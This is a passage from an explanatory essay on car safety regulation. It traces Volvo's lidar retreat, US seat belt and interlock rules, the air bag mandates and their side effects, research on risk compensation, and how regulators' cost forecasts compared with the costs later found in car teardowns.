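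Volvo's reasons for cutting back on lidar changed over time. When it made lidar optional, it cited customer demand and a limited supply of the hardware, Carscoops reported. When it dropped lidar, it cited supply-chain risk and said the supplier, Luminar, had failed to meet its contract, according to a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Volvo Ends Relationship With Luminar, Drops Lidar For 2026 Models*. Luminar, in which Volvo owned a stake, had sued over the earlier change, according to CarExpert's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*. Luminar had also missed an interest payment, and it later went bankrupt. In August 2026 Khanas, in *Новые электромобили Volvo будут выходить без иновационной опции*, reported a further reason, that the sensor produced more data than the car's computer could handle.

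Lautier writes in *Volvo éteint définitivement le lidar de ses EX90* that the lidar on the cars Volvo delivered only collected data and never protected anyone, because the functions meant to use it never arrived. He puts the discount for cars without it at €1,500, which is less than 2% of a price above €80,000 and a smaller share than Mercedes charged for its air bag in 1981. The sensor may have cost Volvo more than the discount buyers received.

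The supplier's collapse makes this a poor test of Volvo's willingness to pay. But Volvo had stopped fitting lidar to every car before it broke with Luminar, and it has since abandoned the planned functions rather than use another supplier's sensor. It says its cars are very safe with or without lidar, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure it once advertised. Khanas reports that Volvo will make no new decision on lidar before 2029.

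## Seat belts required by law, from the early 1960s

In 1956 about six in seven Ford buyers went without seat belts. By 1965 all new American cars came with lap belts for the driver and the outer front passenger. State laws probably explain most of the change.

### State laws on fitting belts

In 1961 Wisconsin began to require lap belts at the two outer front seats of every new car sold there. New York required only anchorages, the strengthened mounting points that let an owner add belts later without drilling through the floor. By 1964 about half the states had such laws, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), an evaluation by a statistician at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

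Building belted cars for some states and unbelted cars for the rest would have saved about $10 a car, if Ronan's figure of $5 a belt still held, but it would have complicated production. The state laws had also removed most of the risk of going first, since Ford and Chevrolet both had to fit belts in many of the places where they competed. American manufacturers extended lap belts to the outer rear seats by the 1967 model year and to the middle front seat by 1968.

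### The 1966 Act and its standards

Accidents killed 93,803 Americans in 1960, and 41% of those deaths involved motor vehicles. Road deaths then rose steeply for five years, alarming Congress and the public, according to an online history, *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*. *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), a law-school outline from the LSU Center for Public Health Law, also lists Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) and pressure from insurers as background to federal regulation. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law on 9 September 1966 and gave the federal government power to set standards for every new car.

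NHTSA publishes each safety standard, usually with a test, and its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* explains that manufacturers must meet the standard and certify that they have done so. The government does not approve cars before they go on sale. One early standard limits how hard a steering column may strike a driver's chest. In the test, a block shaped like a human torso hits the steering wheel at 22 feet per second (15 mph), and the force on the block may not exceed 2,500 pounds. Manufacturers could choose their own designs, and they came up with about five kinds of collapsing column.

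Makers design for the test, but real crashes vary more. Kahane writes that most steering columns collapse well when the driver hits them straight on, but that engineers have questioned how they perform in off-centre impacts. The wording of a test can also matter a good deal to a company. FreightWaves' *OEMs win one in DC* reports that NHTSA rewrote its test for belt anchorages in 2024 after a court case with Chrysler over where the tester should place the block that pulls on the belt.

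The agency proposed its first standards in December 1966 and issued them in February 1967, and they took effect on 1 January 1968. It moved quickly partly because it borrowed from existing Society of Automotive Engineers recommendations. The standards required a lap belt at every seat. They also required shoulder belts at the outer front seats if a test dummy wearing only a lap belt could reach the frame above the windscreen. Most new cars got shoulder belts as a result.

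Manufacturers had fitted some of the required features well before the deadline, while others spread only when the rule arrived:

| Feature | Federal standard in force | Which cars had it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Front lap belts | January 1968 | All new American cars by 1964 or 1965 |
| Collapsing steering column | January 1968 | All 1967 models that GM, Chrysler and American Motors built in North America |
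| Head restraints | January 1969 | 3% of 1967 models, 12% of 1968 models |
| Three-point front belts | September 1973 | Volvo from 1963; Volkswagen and apparently three other German makes from 1968 |

Head restraints reached 88% of cars in the 1969 model year, clearly mainly because of the rule. The steering column is harder to classify. Manufacturers were developing it before the agency existed, but the government had also written a similar requirement for the cars it bought, effective from October 1967. Firms that expect a rule have reason to start early, so early fitting overstates what competition alone would have produced. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates the voluntary cost of such equipment from the cost attributable to the rules.

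Applying a law equally to all competitors does not ensure that the required feature works. NHTSA estimated that the collapsing column cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12%. But it found no measurable benefit from a lock on the folding front seats of two-door cars, which a standard had also required since 1968. The agency ran 28 simulated crashes, half with the locks and half without, and the dummies' average injuries were the same in both groups. In tests at 26.5 mph with a dummy in the back seat, the dummy's weight broke the lock or tore the front seat from its track every time.

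### The 1974 interlock

By 1968 every new car had seat belts, but few people wore them. Shoulder belts were worn least, because American manufacturers had mostly installed them as separate straps that had to be fastened on their own. Only 15 to 25% of the people who buckled the lap belt also wore the shoulder belt.

Advertising campaigns had little effect. From January 1972 NHTSA required a light and buzzer that came on when the car was driven with a front-seat occupant unbelted, except in cars that protected their occupants automatically, for example with air bags. Drivers silenced the buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. For the 1974 models, NHTSA then required an interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the front-seat occupants had put on their belts. Each occupant had to sit down first and then either latch the belt or pull it out by more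 than four inches, so leaving the belt buckled no longer worked.

NHTSA had tested the idea very little. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), an expert review, found only one earlier study funded by the agency, Cohen and Brown (1973), which compared rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer, and 56% in cars with both a buzzer and an interlock, not significantly more than with the buzzer alone. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. The buzzer's success in rental cars was misleading, because renters have little reason to tamper with a car they don't own. An earlier study of privately owned cars had found that the buzzer made no difference.

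The interlock raised belt use at first. Robertson (1975) observed drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities. Belts were worn by 25 to 28% of drivers in 1972 and 1973 models with the buzzer and 59% in 1974 models with the interlock. A later NHTSA survey of 19 cities found 67% belt use in cars with the interlock. These gains shrank as owners disconnected the device or found ways around it.

Many other owners complained to Congress. The interlock stopped an unbelted driver from even idling the engine or moving the car a few yards, and much of the public was not yet convinced that belts were safe. Congress abolished the rule on 27 October 1974, about fourteen months after it took effect. The new law (U.S. Code, 2009) barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to meet a standard. It also ruled out any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver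 turned the key. President Gerald Ford's *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974) nevertheless called the act a renewed commitment to highway safety.

The interlock put no carmaker at a disadvantage, because every 1974 model had to have one. But its main drawback was that it annoyed drivers several times a day, and requiring it of every manufacturer did not make it less annoying. Drivers could not avoid the device by buying a different new car, but they could cut a wire to disable it or write to their representative. The 1968 belt requirement met no comparable revolt, probably in part because people who disliked belts could choose not to wear them.

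The eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without it. Congress did not lift the limit on buzzers until 2012. The current law, *Nonuse of safety belts* in the U.S. Code, still forbids NHTSA to require an interlock but no longer stops it from accepting one. In December 2024 the agency finalized a rule requiring longer warnings, starting in September 2026 for front seats and September 2027 for rear seats, according to ABC News' *US to require passenger vehicles to sound alarms*. Motor1's *Buckle Up* reports that in a moving car the front-seat chime must continue until the occupant buckles up. Congress banned roughly the same kind of continuous buzzer in 1974. Drivers may tolerate it better now that nine in ten already wear a belt and will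 seldom hear it.

### Laws on wearing belts

Australia and several European countries required people to wear belts in the 1970s. No American state did until New York in December 1984. A federal rule that year required air bags or other automatic protection, but the requirement would be dropped if enough states passed belt laws. The car industry responded with a large lobbying campaign for belt laws through a new organization, Traffic Safety Now. Carmakers had reason to prefer these laws, which cost them nothing per car. By 1992 laws on wearing belts covered 93% of the US population.

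Under a primary law, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under a secondary law, they can ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the driver for something else. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), the economists Cohen and Einav used state figures for 1983 to 1997 to estimate that a secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22. In state surveys from 1998 and 1999, belt use also averaged 6 points higher where a ticket cost at least $30.

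Americans resisted these laws too. Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon each passed one, repealed it and brought it back within about two years. But a driver could break a belt law on any given trip at a small risk of a fine, and could not do the same with an interlock that was still connected, which may explain why the laws lasted. They also worked slowly:

| Year | Share of people wearing belts |
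|---|---|
| 1981 | about 11% |
| 1994 | 58% |
| 1997 | 68% |
| 2025 | 91.3% |

The 1994 figure comes from the first national observation survey, which Polson, Werth and Enriquez describe in *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*. The latest figure comes from NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). In 1997, national seat belt use reached about the level that new cars with interlocks had reached in 1974.

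The gap in belt use between states with primary laws and other states has narrowed. A 2002 survey found rates of 80% and 69%, respectively, and the 2025 rates were 91.9% and 88.7%. In 2025, 35 states had primary laws, and New Hampshire still had no belt law for adults.

### How many lives belts save

Early studies compared injuries among belted and unbelted people in crashes and credited belts with reductions of 35 to 78%. The researchers knew that these figures were probably too high, because belt wearers tend to be careful drivers. Volvo's study probably had the same problem. NHTSA later avoided this problem by comparing two people in the same car. In fatal crashes in which neither front occupant wore a belt, 18,990 drivers and 20,707 front passengers died, or 0.917 driver deaths per passenger death. When only the driver wore a lap belt, 177 drivers and 274 passengers died, or 0.646. Since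 both people were in the same crash, the driver's careful habits cannot explain the difference, and the belt appears to have cut the driver's risk by 1 − 0.646/0.917, or 30%. Combining this with three similar comparisons gave an average of 27% for lap belts in cars. NHTSA uses 45% for three-point belts.

The agency uses such percentages and the number of deaths that occurred to calculate how many more people would have died without belts. It estimates that belts saved 14,955 people aged five and over in 2017. Kahane estimates that all vehicle safety technologies, including belts, saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. His yearly figure grew from 115 in 1960, when few people wore lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012.

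These calculations assume that people drive the same way with a belt as without one.

### Whether belted drivers take more risks

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers who feel better protected drive less carefully and have more crashes. This offsets some of a seat belt's benefit to the wearer and puts pedestrians and cyclists, who gain nothing from the belt, in more danger. In principle, a belt law could therefore increase total deaths. But if a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death in a crash by 45%, the wearer would have to have 82% more crashes of the same severity to cancel the benefit (1/0.55 = 1.82).

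Belts in cars can affect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only by changing how people drive, so deaths among these groups can be used to test whether belts make drivers less careful. Early tests gave mixed results. Some found that these deaths rose with belt use, but this could be because people are more likely to buckle up where and when the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that followed from state laws, which took effect in different years in different states. They found that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no significant effect on people outside cars.

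They also found that belts saved fewer lives than the government claimed. They estimated that raising use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. One possible explanation, which doesn't assume that belts make people drive less carefully, is that cautious people obey a new belt law first and the drivers most likely to crash hold out longest. NHTSA's figures for 2024 fit this explanation. In daytime observations, 8.8% of people in front seats were unbelted, but unbelted people made up 39.7% of daytime front-seat deaths. They were therefore about seven times as likely to die, although the belt itself accounts for less than a twofold difference. The rest presumably comes from who they are and how they, or the people driving them, behave on the road.

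*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's results and added data up to 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9%, while secondary laws had a smaller effect that depended on the statistical method. If a primary law raises belt use from 30% to 52%, and belts cut the risk of death by 45%, deaths should fall by about 11%. The actual fall could have been smaller because drivers took more risks or because dangerous drivers were late to comply. Riskier driving should also kill more people outside vehicles, but most of the paper's estimates showed no such increase, which favours the second explanation.

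However, when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked upgrades from secondary to primary laws with more deaths outside vehicles. So Peltzman's effect may exist to some extent. During Cohen and Einav's period, about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died on US roads each year. For riskier driving to cancel a 5 to 9% fall in occupant deaths, the other deaths would have had to rise by 35 to 63%, which researchers could hardly have missed.

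## Air bags, from rejection to requirement, 1969 to 1998

Most Americans did not wear seat belts, so US regulators spent more than twenty years pressing carmakers to install air bags, which work without any action by the occupant.

When sensors detect a severe frontal crash, a control unit ignites a propellant, which produces gas that fills a nylon bag in the steering wheel or dashboard. In a crash into a wall at 30 to 35 mph, people stay in their seats for about the first 50 milliseconds. After that an unbelted person flies forward at close to the car's original speed, so the bag has to be full by then. Kahane writes that early bags often burst out at 200 mph or more. Vents release the gas as the body sinks into the bag. Front air bags do almost nothing in rollovers, rear impacts and most side impacts.

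NHTSA announced in 1969 that it was considering air bags or other automatic protection, and proposed a rule in 1970. It first set a deadline of January 1972, then postponed or cancelled it several times, partly because of concern about children and a lack of support from industry and the public. In 1974 it predicted that air bags would cut an unbelted person's risk of death by 32% and save 9,000 lives a year. It had assumed that a bag that protected dummies in a 35 mph test would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes up to that speed. Data from real crashes later showed a 14% reduction for unbelted drivers.

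### General Motors' option, 1974 to 1976

GM sold air bags to the public before any law required them. It offered them on large Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles from the 1974 to the 1976 model year, at a price that rose from $225 to $315, and had the capacity to equip 300,000 cars. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) counts 10,243 sales among the 2.2 million cars on which the option was available, or 0.46%. (Kahane gives 10,281.) Even the 0.46% overstates demand, since nearly half of the owners in a 1976 survey said they had air bags because the car they wanted already came with them. By comparison, at least 11% of Ford's buyers ordered seat belts in 1956, and 17% of German S-Class buyers chose Mercedes' air bag in the early 1980s.

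A study that NHTSA commissioned in 1982 attributed much of the air bag's poor sales to GM's marketing. Many dealers doubted the device. GM advertised it as a convenience that did away with the shoulder belt, while customers worried that it would go off by accident, block their view or cost a lot to replace. Buyers who chose it also could not have a tilting steering wheel, a popular option on expensive cars.

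NHTSA concluded that air bags could sell as an option if a manufacturer marketed them well. Only 4% of people who owned cars with air bags said they would refuse them on their next car even at no extra cost, compared with 30% of GM owners without them. But a 1978 telephone survey is evidence against NHTSA's conclusion. At first, 47% of people preferred air bags to ordinary belts. The share fell to 41% when they heard the price was $200, to 25% when they heard that replacing a used bag cost $500, and to 14% after they had heard about other costs and how well bags and belts worked. Most of this information concerned costs, which would put people off almost anything, but buyers would almost certainly have learned the price anyway.

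### A rule withdrawn and restored

In January 1977 William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, negotiated a trial of air bags with the carmakers. GM agreed to build 300,000 cars with air bags and Ford 140,000, at an expected price of $100 for both front seats. Three insurers promised 30% off medical coverage for people who bought cars with automatic protection. But the agreement released the companies if the government issued a mandate. That June Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, ordered automatic protection for all cars by the 1984 model year, starting with the largest, and the companies abandoned the trial. No carmaker offered air bags in the United States again until Mercedes did on some 1984 models.

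Carmakers could comply with Adams's rule by installing either air bags or automatic belts, which move into place around a person who sits down and closes the door. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, found high returns to society from automatic belts and mixed returns from air bags. By 1981 nearly all the major manufacturers planned to use automatic belts, and NHTSA thought people would detach them. That October, before the requirement had taken effect, NHTSA withdrew it on the grounds that it would cost a lot and might add little to safety.

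State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the withdrawal in court. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary and capricious because NHTSA had not adequately explained it. If the problem was that people could detach the belts, the agency could have required air bags or belts that did not detach. The Court ordered neither and sent the matter back to the agency to reconsider.

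In July 1984 a new NHTSA rule required carmakers to put automatic protection in 10% of their 1987 models, 25% of their 1988 models, 40% of their 1989 models and every car from September 1989. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, so the industry lobbied hard for them. Most people soon lived under such a law, but the requirement stayed in force because too few of the laws met federal conditions, which included a fine of at least $25.

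The rule gave air bags extra credit during the phase-in but still allowed automatic belts, which NHTSA expected to add $40 to the price of a car, compared with $220 for a driver's air bag. Of the 1987 cars that complied, 91% used automatic belts, and carmakers went on to sell 31 million cars with them. About 14 million of these had a three-point automatic belt with an ordinary buckle. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, checked 253 such cars parked in 1987, owners had unbuckled the belt in over 99% of them and were using it like a manual belt, if they used it at all, as NHTSA had predicted in 1981. Selling these buckled belts was regulatory arbitrage, since it met the letter of the rule at low cost without lowering the risk. The other type, a shoulder strap that people mostly left connected, cut deaths by about 32%, compared with 45% for a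 manual three-point belt, probably because many users never fastened the separate lap belt.

In 1991 Congress ended the choice by directing NHTSA to require air bags in all passenger vehicles by September 1998.

### How fast air bags spread

Kahane's figures for new cars show how the fitting of air bags compares with the deadlines:

| Model year | Cars that needed automatic protection under the 1984 rule | Cars with a driver's air bag | Cars with a passenger air bag |
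|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | none | 0.1% | none |
| 1986 | none | 0.5% | none |
| 1987 | 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 1988 | 25% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1989 | 40% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 1990 | all | 26% | 1.4% |
| 1991 | all | 33% | 0.6% |
| 1992 | all | 51% | 4.5% |
| 1993 | all | 63% | 12% |
| 1994 | all | 84% | 55% |
| 1995 | all | 99.5% | 89% |
| 1996 | all | almost 100% | 93% |
| 1997 | all | 100% | 100% |

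The measured level of voluntary air bag uptake depends on which legal requirement is used as the baseline. Every 1997 car had two front air bags, a year before the 1991 Act required them, but only 0.5% of 1986 models had air bags before the 1984 rule took effect. GM had reached about the same share ten years earlier.

Congress passed the Act in December 1991, when the 1992 models were already on sale. About half of new cars had a driver's air bag before the Act could have had any effect, but fewer than one in twenty had one for the passenger. The sharpest rises came at the deadlines of the earlier rule. The share of cars with a driver's air bag rose from 3% to 26% in the 1990 model year, the first in which every car needed automatic protection. NHTSA let carmakers that fitted a driver's air bag keep an ordinary belt on the passenger's side until September 1993. When that exemption ended,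 the share with a passenger air bag rose from 12% to 55%. By then carmakers also knew that the Act would soon require passenger air bags, so the figures don't show how much of that rise was due to each deadline.

### Whether buyers or rules moved the market

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that carmakers offered air bags because buyers would pay for them. They argued that buyers became more willing to pay as they learned from the press and from friends how air bags had performed in crashes, and that the market worked efficiently on the whole. This would also help explain GM's failure, since hardly anybody in 1974 knew someone an air bag had saved. *Advanced Air Bags* (1998), a filing by the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, makes a similar case. It quotes NHTSA's 1996 statement to Congress that the trend towards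 air bags was established before the requirement.

The best evidence for this view is that carmakers gave up automatic belts, a cheaper way to comply. Chrysler committed itself in mid-1988 to replacing them with air bags, and other American manufacturers followed within about three years. Light trucks, which include vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, are a further test because the automatic protection rule did not apply to them until September 1994. Most already had a driver's air bag by then, and none ever had automatic belts. However, NHTSA had adopted the extension to light trucks in 1991, so their makers knew the requirement was coming.

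The rule also changed what buyers were choosing between. Suppose a buyer in the late 1980s valued a driver's air bag at $200 and an automatic belt at nothing. Without a rule, the buyer would take an ordinary belt and refuse to pay $220 for the air bag. Once the rule removed the ordinary belt, the choice was between a $40 automatic belt and a $220 air bag, and the buyer would pay the extra $180 for the air bag. Carmakers would then observe a real preference for air bags, but one that existed only because of the rule. Mannering and Winston may therefore be right that people would pay for air bags, but this does not show that air bags would have spread as fast in an unregulated market. By contrast, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, attribute the arrival of air bags in particular models to federal regulation, and use it to estimate how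 much people would pay for them in used cars.

Insurers and lawsuits also pushed carmakers toward air bags, though it is hard to say how strongly. State Farm kept the rule alive in court. Insurers' discounts probably mattered less, since NHTSA estimated in 1984 that a pair of front air bags would cost $364 and save $76 to $158 in premiums over a car's life. Injured drivers sued carmakers for leaving air bags out, and the Supreme Court did not block such suits until 2000, in a case about a 1987 Honda.

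Carmakers probably abandoned ordinary belts when they did because of the 1984 rule. Because buyers preferred air bags, most carmakers had moved to them before Congress required it.

### What the air bags did

NHTSA estimates that a front air bag cuts a driver's risk of death by 12%, in addition to any reduction from a belt. As in its estimates for belts, NHTSA assumes that people don't drive less carefully because they feel protected. An increase of about 14% in crashes of the same severity would cancel the air bag's benefit, compared with 82% for a belt.

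Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, used data on individual drivers to test whether people drive less carefully when their cars are safer. They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire air bags and antilock brakes, and that neither feature had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra protection to make faster trips. The benefit may also have been too small to detect in such data, so the study is weak evidence that air bags did nothing.

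The Mercatus Center reports NHTSA figures showing that by mid-1998 air bags had saved about 3,148 people, 72% of them unbelted, and killed 105. The dead were 61 children, 40 drivers and 4 adult passengers. They were very close to the bag when it inflated, often in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Some were infants in rear-facing seats, whose heads lay right beside the dashboard. Others were unbelted children thrown forward by braking, or short drivers who sat close to the wheel. By the start of 2009, air bags of the early type had killed 264 people.

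According to Kahane, early air bags raised the risk of death for front-seat passengers aged 12 and under by 22%. For infants in rear-facing seats, the risk in a head-on impact was about five and a half times as high with an air bag as without one.

NHTSA's test made this worse. Carmakers had to crash each model into a wall at 30 mph with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in the front seat, and keep the forces on the dummy below set limits. Only a large, forceful bag can stop an unbelted man of that size in time. Protecting unbelted people was a reasonable priority in the early 1980s, when fewer than one person in five wore a belt. By 1994 most people wore belts, but carmakers still had to pass the same test, even if they wanted to sell a gentler air bag to families who buckled up.

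Mercatus Center uses the deaths to argue that even a rule which leaves the design to manufacturers can lock in a poor technology, and that informed buyers should decide for themselves. The first point is well supported, but the second is weaker because it assumes that buyers' choices affect only themselves, when they also affect children in the passenger seat, who have no say. The filing also cites NHTSA data in which belted people suffered more serious injuries with an air bag than without one. Kahane later dismissed a similar result as implausible and, with a better method, found 12% fewer serious injuries among belted people with air bags.

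NHTSA and the carmakers knew of the danger to children in advance. GM had raised it in its comments on the 1984 rule. In its analysis that year, NHTSA compared the air bag to a drug that saves many lives but has limited side effects for some, and expected few children to be near the dashboard when a bag went off. It thought new state laws on child seats would reduce the number further, but a rear-facing seat in the front of the car turned out to be the most dangerous place for a child. The same analysis described bags that could inflate at two strengths, and a switch in the seat that could detect a child, for less than $10 a car. NHTSA did not begin phasing in a requirement for such features until 2003. Competition did not produce them earlier either, probably because few parents knew of the danger, so few would have paid to avoid it.

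In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the wall crash with a sled test, in which the car slows more gradually. Carmakers responded mostly by removing some of the propellant, and the pressure in the average driver's bag then rose about 24% more slowly. In low- and moderate-speed crashes, the redesigned air bags killed 83% fewer infants and children than the old ones and 70% fewer drivers sitting too close. They protected belted drivers and older passengers as well as before. About 80% of 1998 cars had the redesigned bags, so carmakers needed only months to make the change once the test allowed it.

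## What safety rules were expected to cost, and what they did cost

Carmakers and NHTSA disagreed about whether to require air bags and about what they cost. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gave both sides' figures in *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992). NHTSA put the cost of a driver's air bag at $220, and the industry put it at about $500.

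GAO gave several reasons for such gaps. Agencies and carmakers shared little cost information. The rules often set a level of performance and left the design open, so nobody could be sure in advance which parts a system would contain. Agencies and carmakers also made different assumptions about how many units manufacturers would build, what the parts would cost, and how much manufacturers and dealers would add for overhead and profit.

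NHTSA's contractors later took apart cars with air bags and priced the parts. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024) compiles the results for the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The table compares the air bag results with the two estimates, all in 2019 dollars. GAO doesn't give a dollar year for either estimate, so the table converts NHTSA's $220 from 1984 dollars, because NHTSA used the same figure in its 1984 rule, and the industry's $500 from 1992 dollars.

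| Driver's air bag | Cost to the buyer (2019 dollars) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's estimate | $467 | |
| Industry's estimate | $834 | |
| Found in 1987 cars | $529 | 26 lb |
| Found in 1992 to 1996 cars | $394 | 13 lb |
| Found in 2007 vehicles | $197 | 4 lb |

NHTSA's estimate was 12% below the cost of early air bags and 19% above the cost in the years when they became common. The industry's $500 estimate was about twice the cost in those later years, and further off if it was in older dollars. NHTSA was less accurate about benefits than about costs. Its 1974 forecast of how much an air bag would cut an unbelted person's risk of death was more than double the reduction later seen in real crashes.

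### Taking cars apart

In a teardown, a contractor chooses models that sell more than 50,000 a year and, where possible, buys the relevant parts of matching cars built before and after a rule. Technicians take the parts apart completely, weigh the pieces, and work out what each one is made of and how the factory made it. They then estimate the cost of the material (including scrap), the minutes of labour, and running expenses such as electricity. The total is the variable cost, which the manufacturer pays for every unit.

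NHTSA multiplies a part's variable cost by 1.51 to estimate what the buyer pays. Variable costs make up about 74% of carmakers' sales revenue, so a carmaker has to charge around 1.36 times the variable cost to cover research, overhead, equipment and profit. Dealers add 11% to that. For a part with a variable cost of $100, the dealer therefore pays $136 and the buyer pays $151.

This mark-up is an average for a whole company. A carmaker facing heavy competition in small cars may recover less than the full cost on those cars and make up the difference on other models, so the teardown figures don't show how much any particular buyer paid. The choice of mark-up also affects the estimates, though not enough to explain the gap between $220 and $500 that GAO reported. The contractors who examined the 1987 air bags used 1.64, and Simons adjusted their results to 1.51. At the higher mark-up, the $529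 estimate for an air bag would have been $574. Different assumptions about production volumes and component prices probably account for much more of the gap.

The 1987 figure comes from only two cars, a Ford Tempo and a Mercedes 190, and the 2007 figure from only four vehicles. The contractors also included the parts that both front air bags share, such as the crash sensors, in the cost of the driver's bag. This makes sense for a car with only a driver's bag, but it lowers the figure for the passenger's bag, which added $156 in the mid-1990s.

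### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how the unit cost of a product falls as total production grows. NHTSA's version assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. If p is the share of the cost that remains after one doubling, then

cost now = earlier cost × p^n,

where n is the number of doublings since the earlier date.

Simons's worked example is the protection that cushions people's heads against the upper interior of a car. A teardown put its cost at $16.62 in 2001, by which time manufacturers had sold 18.0 million vehicles with it. By 2019 they had sold 306.0 million, 17 times as many, or 4.09 doublings. Each doubling multiplies the cost by p, which is 0.93 for this feature, so 4.09 doublings multiply it by 0.743, giving a 2019 cost of $12.35. The same formula gives $20.04 for 1999, when manufacturers had sold only 3.0 million.

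The cost fell by 17% in the first two years and by 26% over the next eighteen. A single year's output can double cumulative production early on, but later another doubling takes a decade.

Only the 2001 cost in this example comes from a teardown. Simons calculated the others using a 7% fall per doubling, the average for five features that NHTSA's contractors had priced at two dates. The rates were 13% for antilock brakes, 9% for adjustable head restraints, 7% for driver's air bags, 5% for brake cylinders and 4% for seat belts. He left out a sixth feature, the collapsing steering column, because its design had changed greatly and its cost had risen slightly. Excluding it is reasonable when measuring learning, but buyers pay for redesigns too, so the average probably somewhat overstates how much costs usually fell.

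Learning also explains only part of the fall in the cost of air bags. Simons's figures for sales and fitting imply that by 2007 manufacturers had sold roughly nine times as many vehicles with driver's air bags as by 1994, a little over three doublings. At 7% per doubling, the cost should have fallen by about a fifth, but it fell by half. Simons suggests that NHTSA's relaxed crash test for unbelted dummies may have saved some money, though he can't say how much. The later teardowns also omitted a padded knee bar, which cost $41 in the mid-1990s, probably because designers had built its function into the dashboard.

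The air bag became cheaper mainly because its electronics and the parts around the bag cost less. According to the parts lists, the control unit and crash sensors cost $186 in the mid-1990s and $106 in 2007, while the driver's bag and its inflator cost $90 and then $88.

Costs did not fall for every requirement. Simons estimates that the cost of a passenger air bag had fallen to $133 by 2003, then rose to $198 in 2004, when carmakers began adding sensors to protect children. For roof strength and fuel-tank safety, he assumes that costs fall only 2% each time cumulative production doubles. Neither requirement can be met by adding a mass-produced part, so engineers must design and test each model to pass.

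### Forecasts and outcomes for 25 rules

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked for rules with both a cost forecast by the regulator and a detailed later estimate of the cost. They found 25, mostly from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome was within 25% of it.

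| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

According to the abstract, total cost was underestimated for six rules, but the rule-by-rule list in the appendix supports only two. Six is the number of rules whose unit cost was underestimated. Unit cost here usually means the cost of removing one ton of pollution, while total cost also depends on how many tons the rule removed.

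The difference between total and unit cost matters because a rule can cost less than expected by achieving less than expected. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules. For seven of these, the forecast of unit cost was also too high, so compliance was cheaper than expected. The unit cost forecast was accurate for two and too low for three.

Companies spent far less than OSHA expected on meeting its emissions limit for coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking, largely because many did not fully comply. OSHA expected employers to meet its lead rule by changing their equipment to keep lead out of the air, but most relied on hygiene and protective gear for workers, and in 1994 exposure still exceeded the legal limit. EPA's ban on the pesticide dinoseb became cheap when EPA gave peanut farmers an exemption to use another pesticide, which harmed the environment in its own way.

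The accuracy of the forecasts also varied with the type of rule. Eight of the 25 rules let firms trade permits or charged them for the regulated activity, and regulators overestimated the unit cost of seven. For the other 17, the unit cost forecast was too high five times, accurate six times and too low six times. These 17 are closer to the rules that required seat belts and air bags in cars, and they don't suggest that regulators usually overestimate the unit cost of such rules. Harrington and colleagues excluded car safety rules from their sample, but they mention one in a footnote, the high-mounted third brake light required by NHTSA, which cost about twice the forecast.

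### Why forecasts miss

The usual explanation for overestimates is that companies find cheaper methods once they have to comply. In 1986, when the United States was planning its phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a. From 1991, most new car air conditioners used it. Within a year of OSHA limiting exposure to vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, a company introduced a better way to strip it from the product, and direct costs came to 20 to 25% of the forecast.

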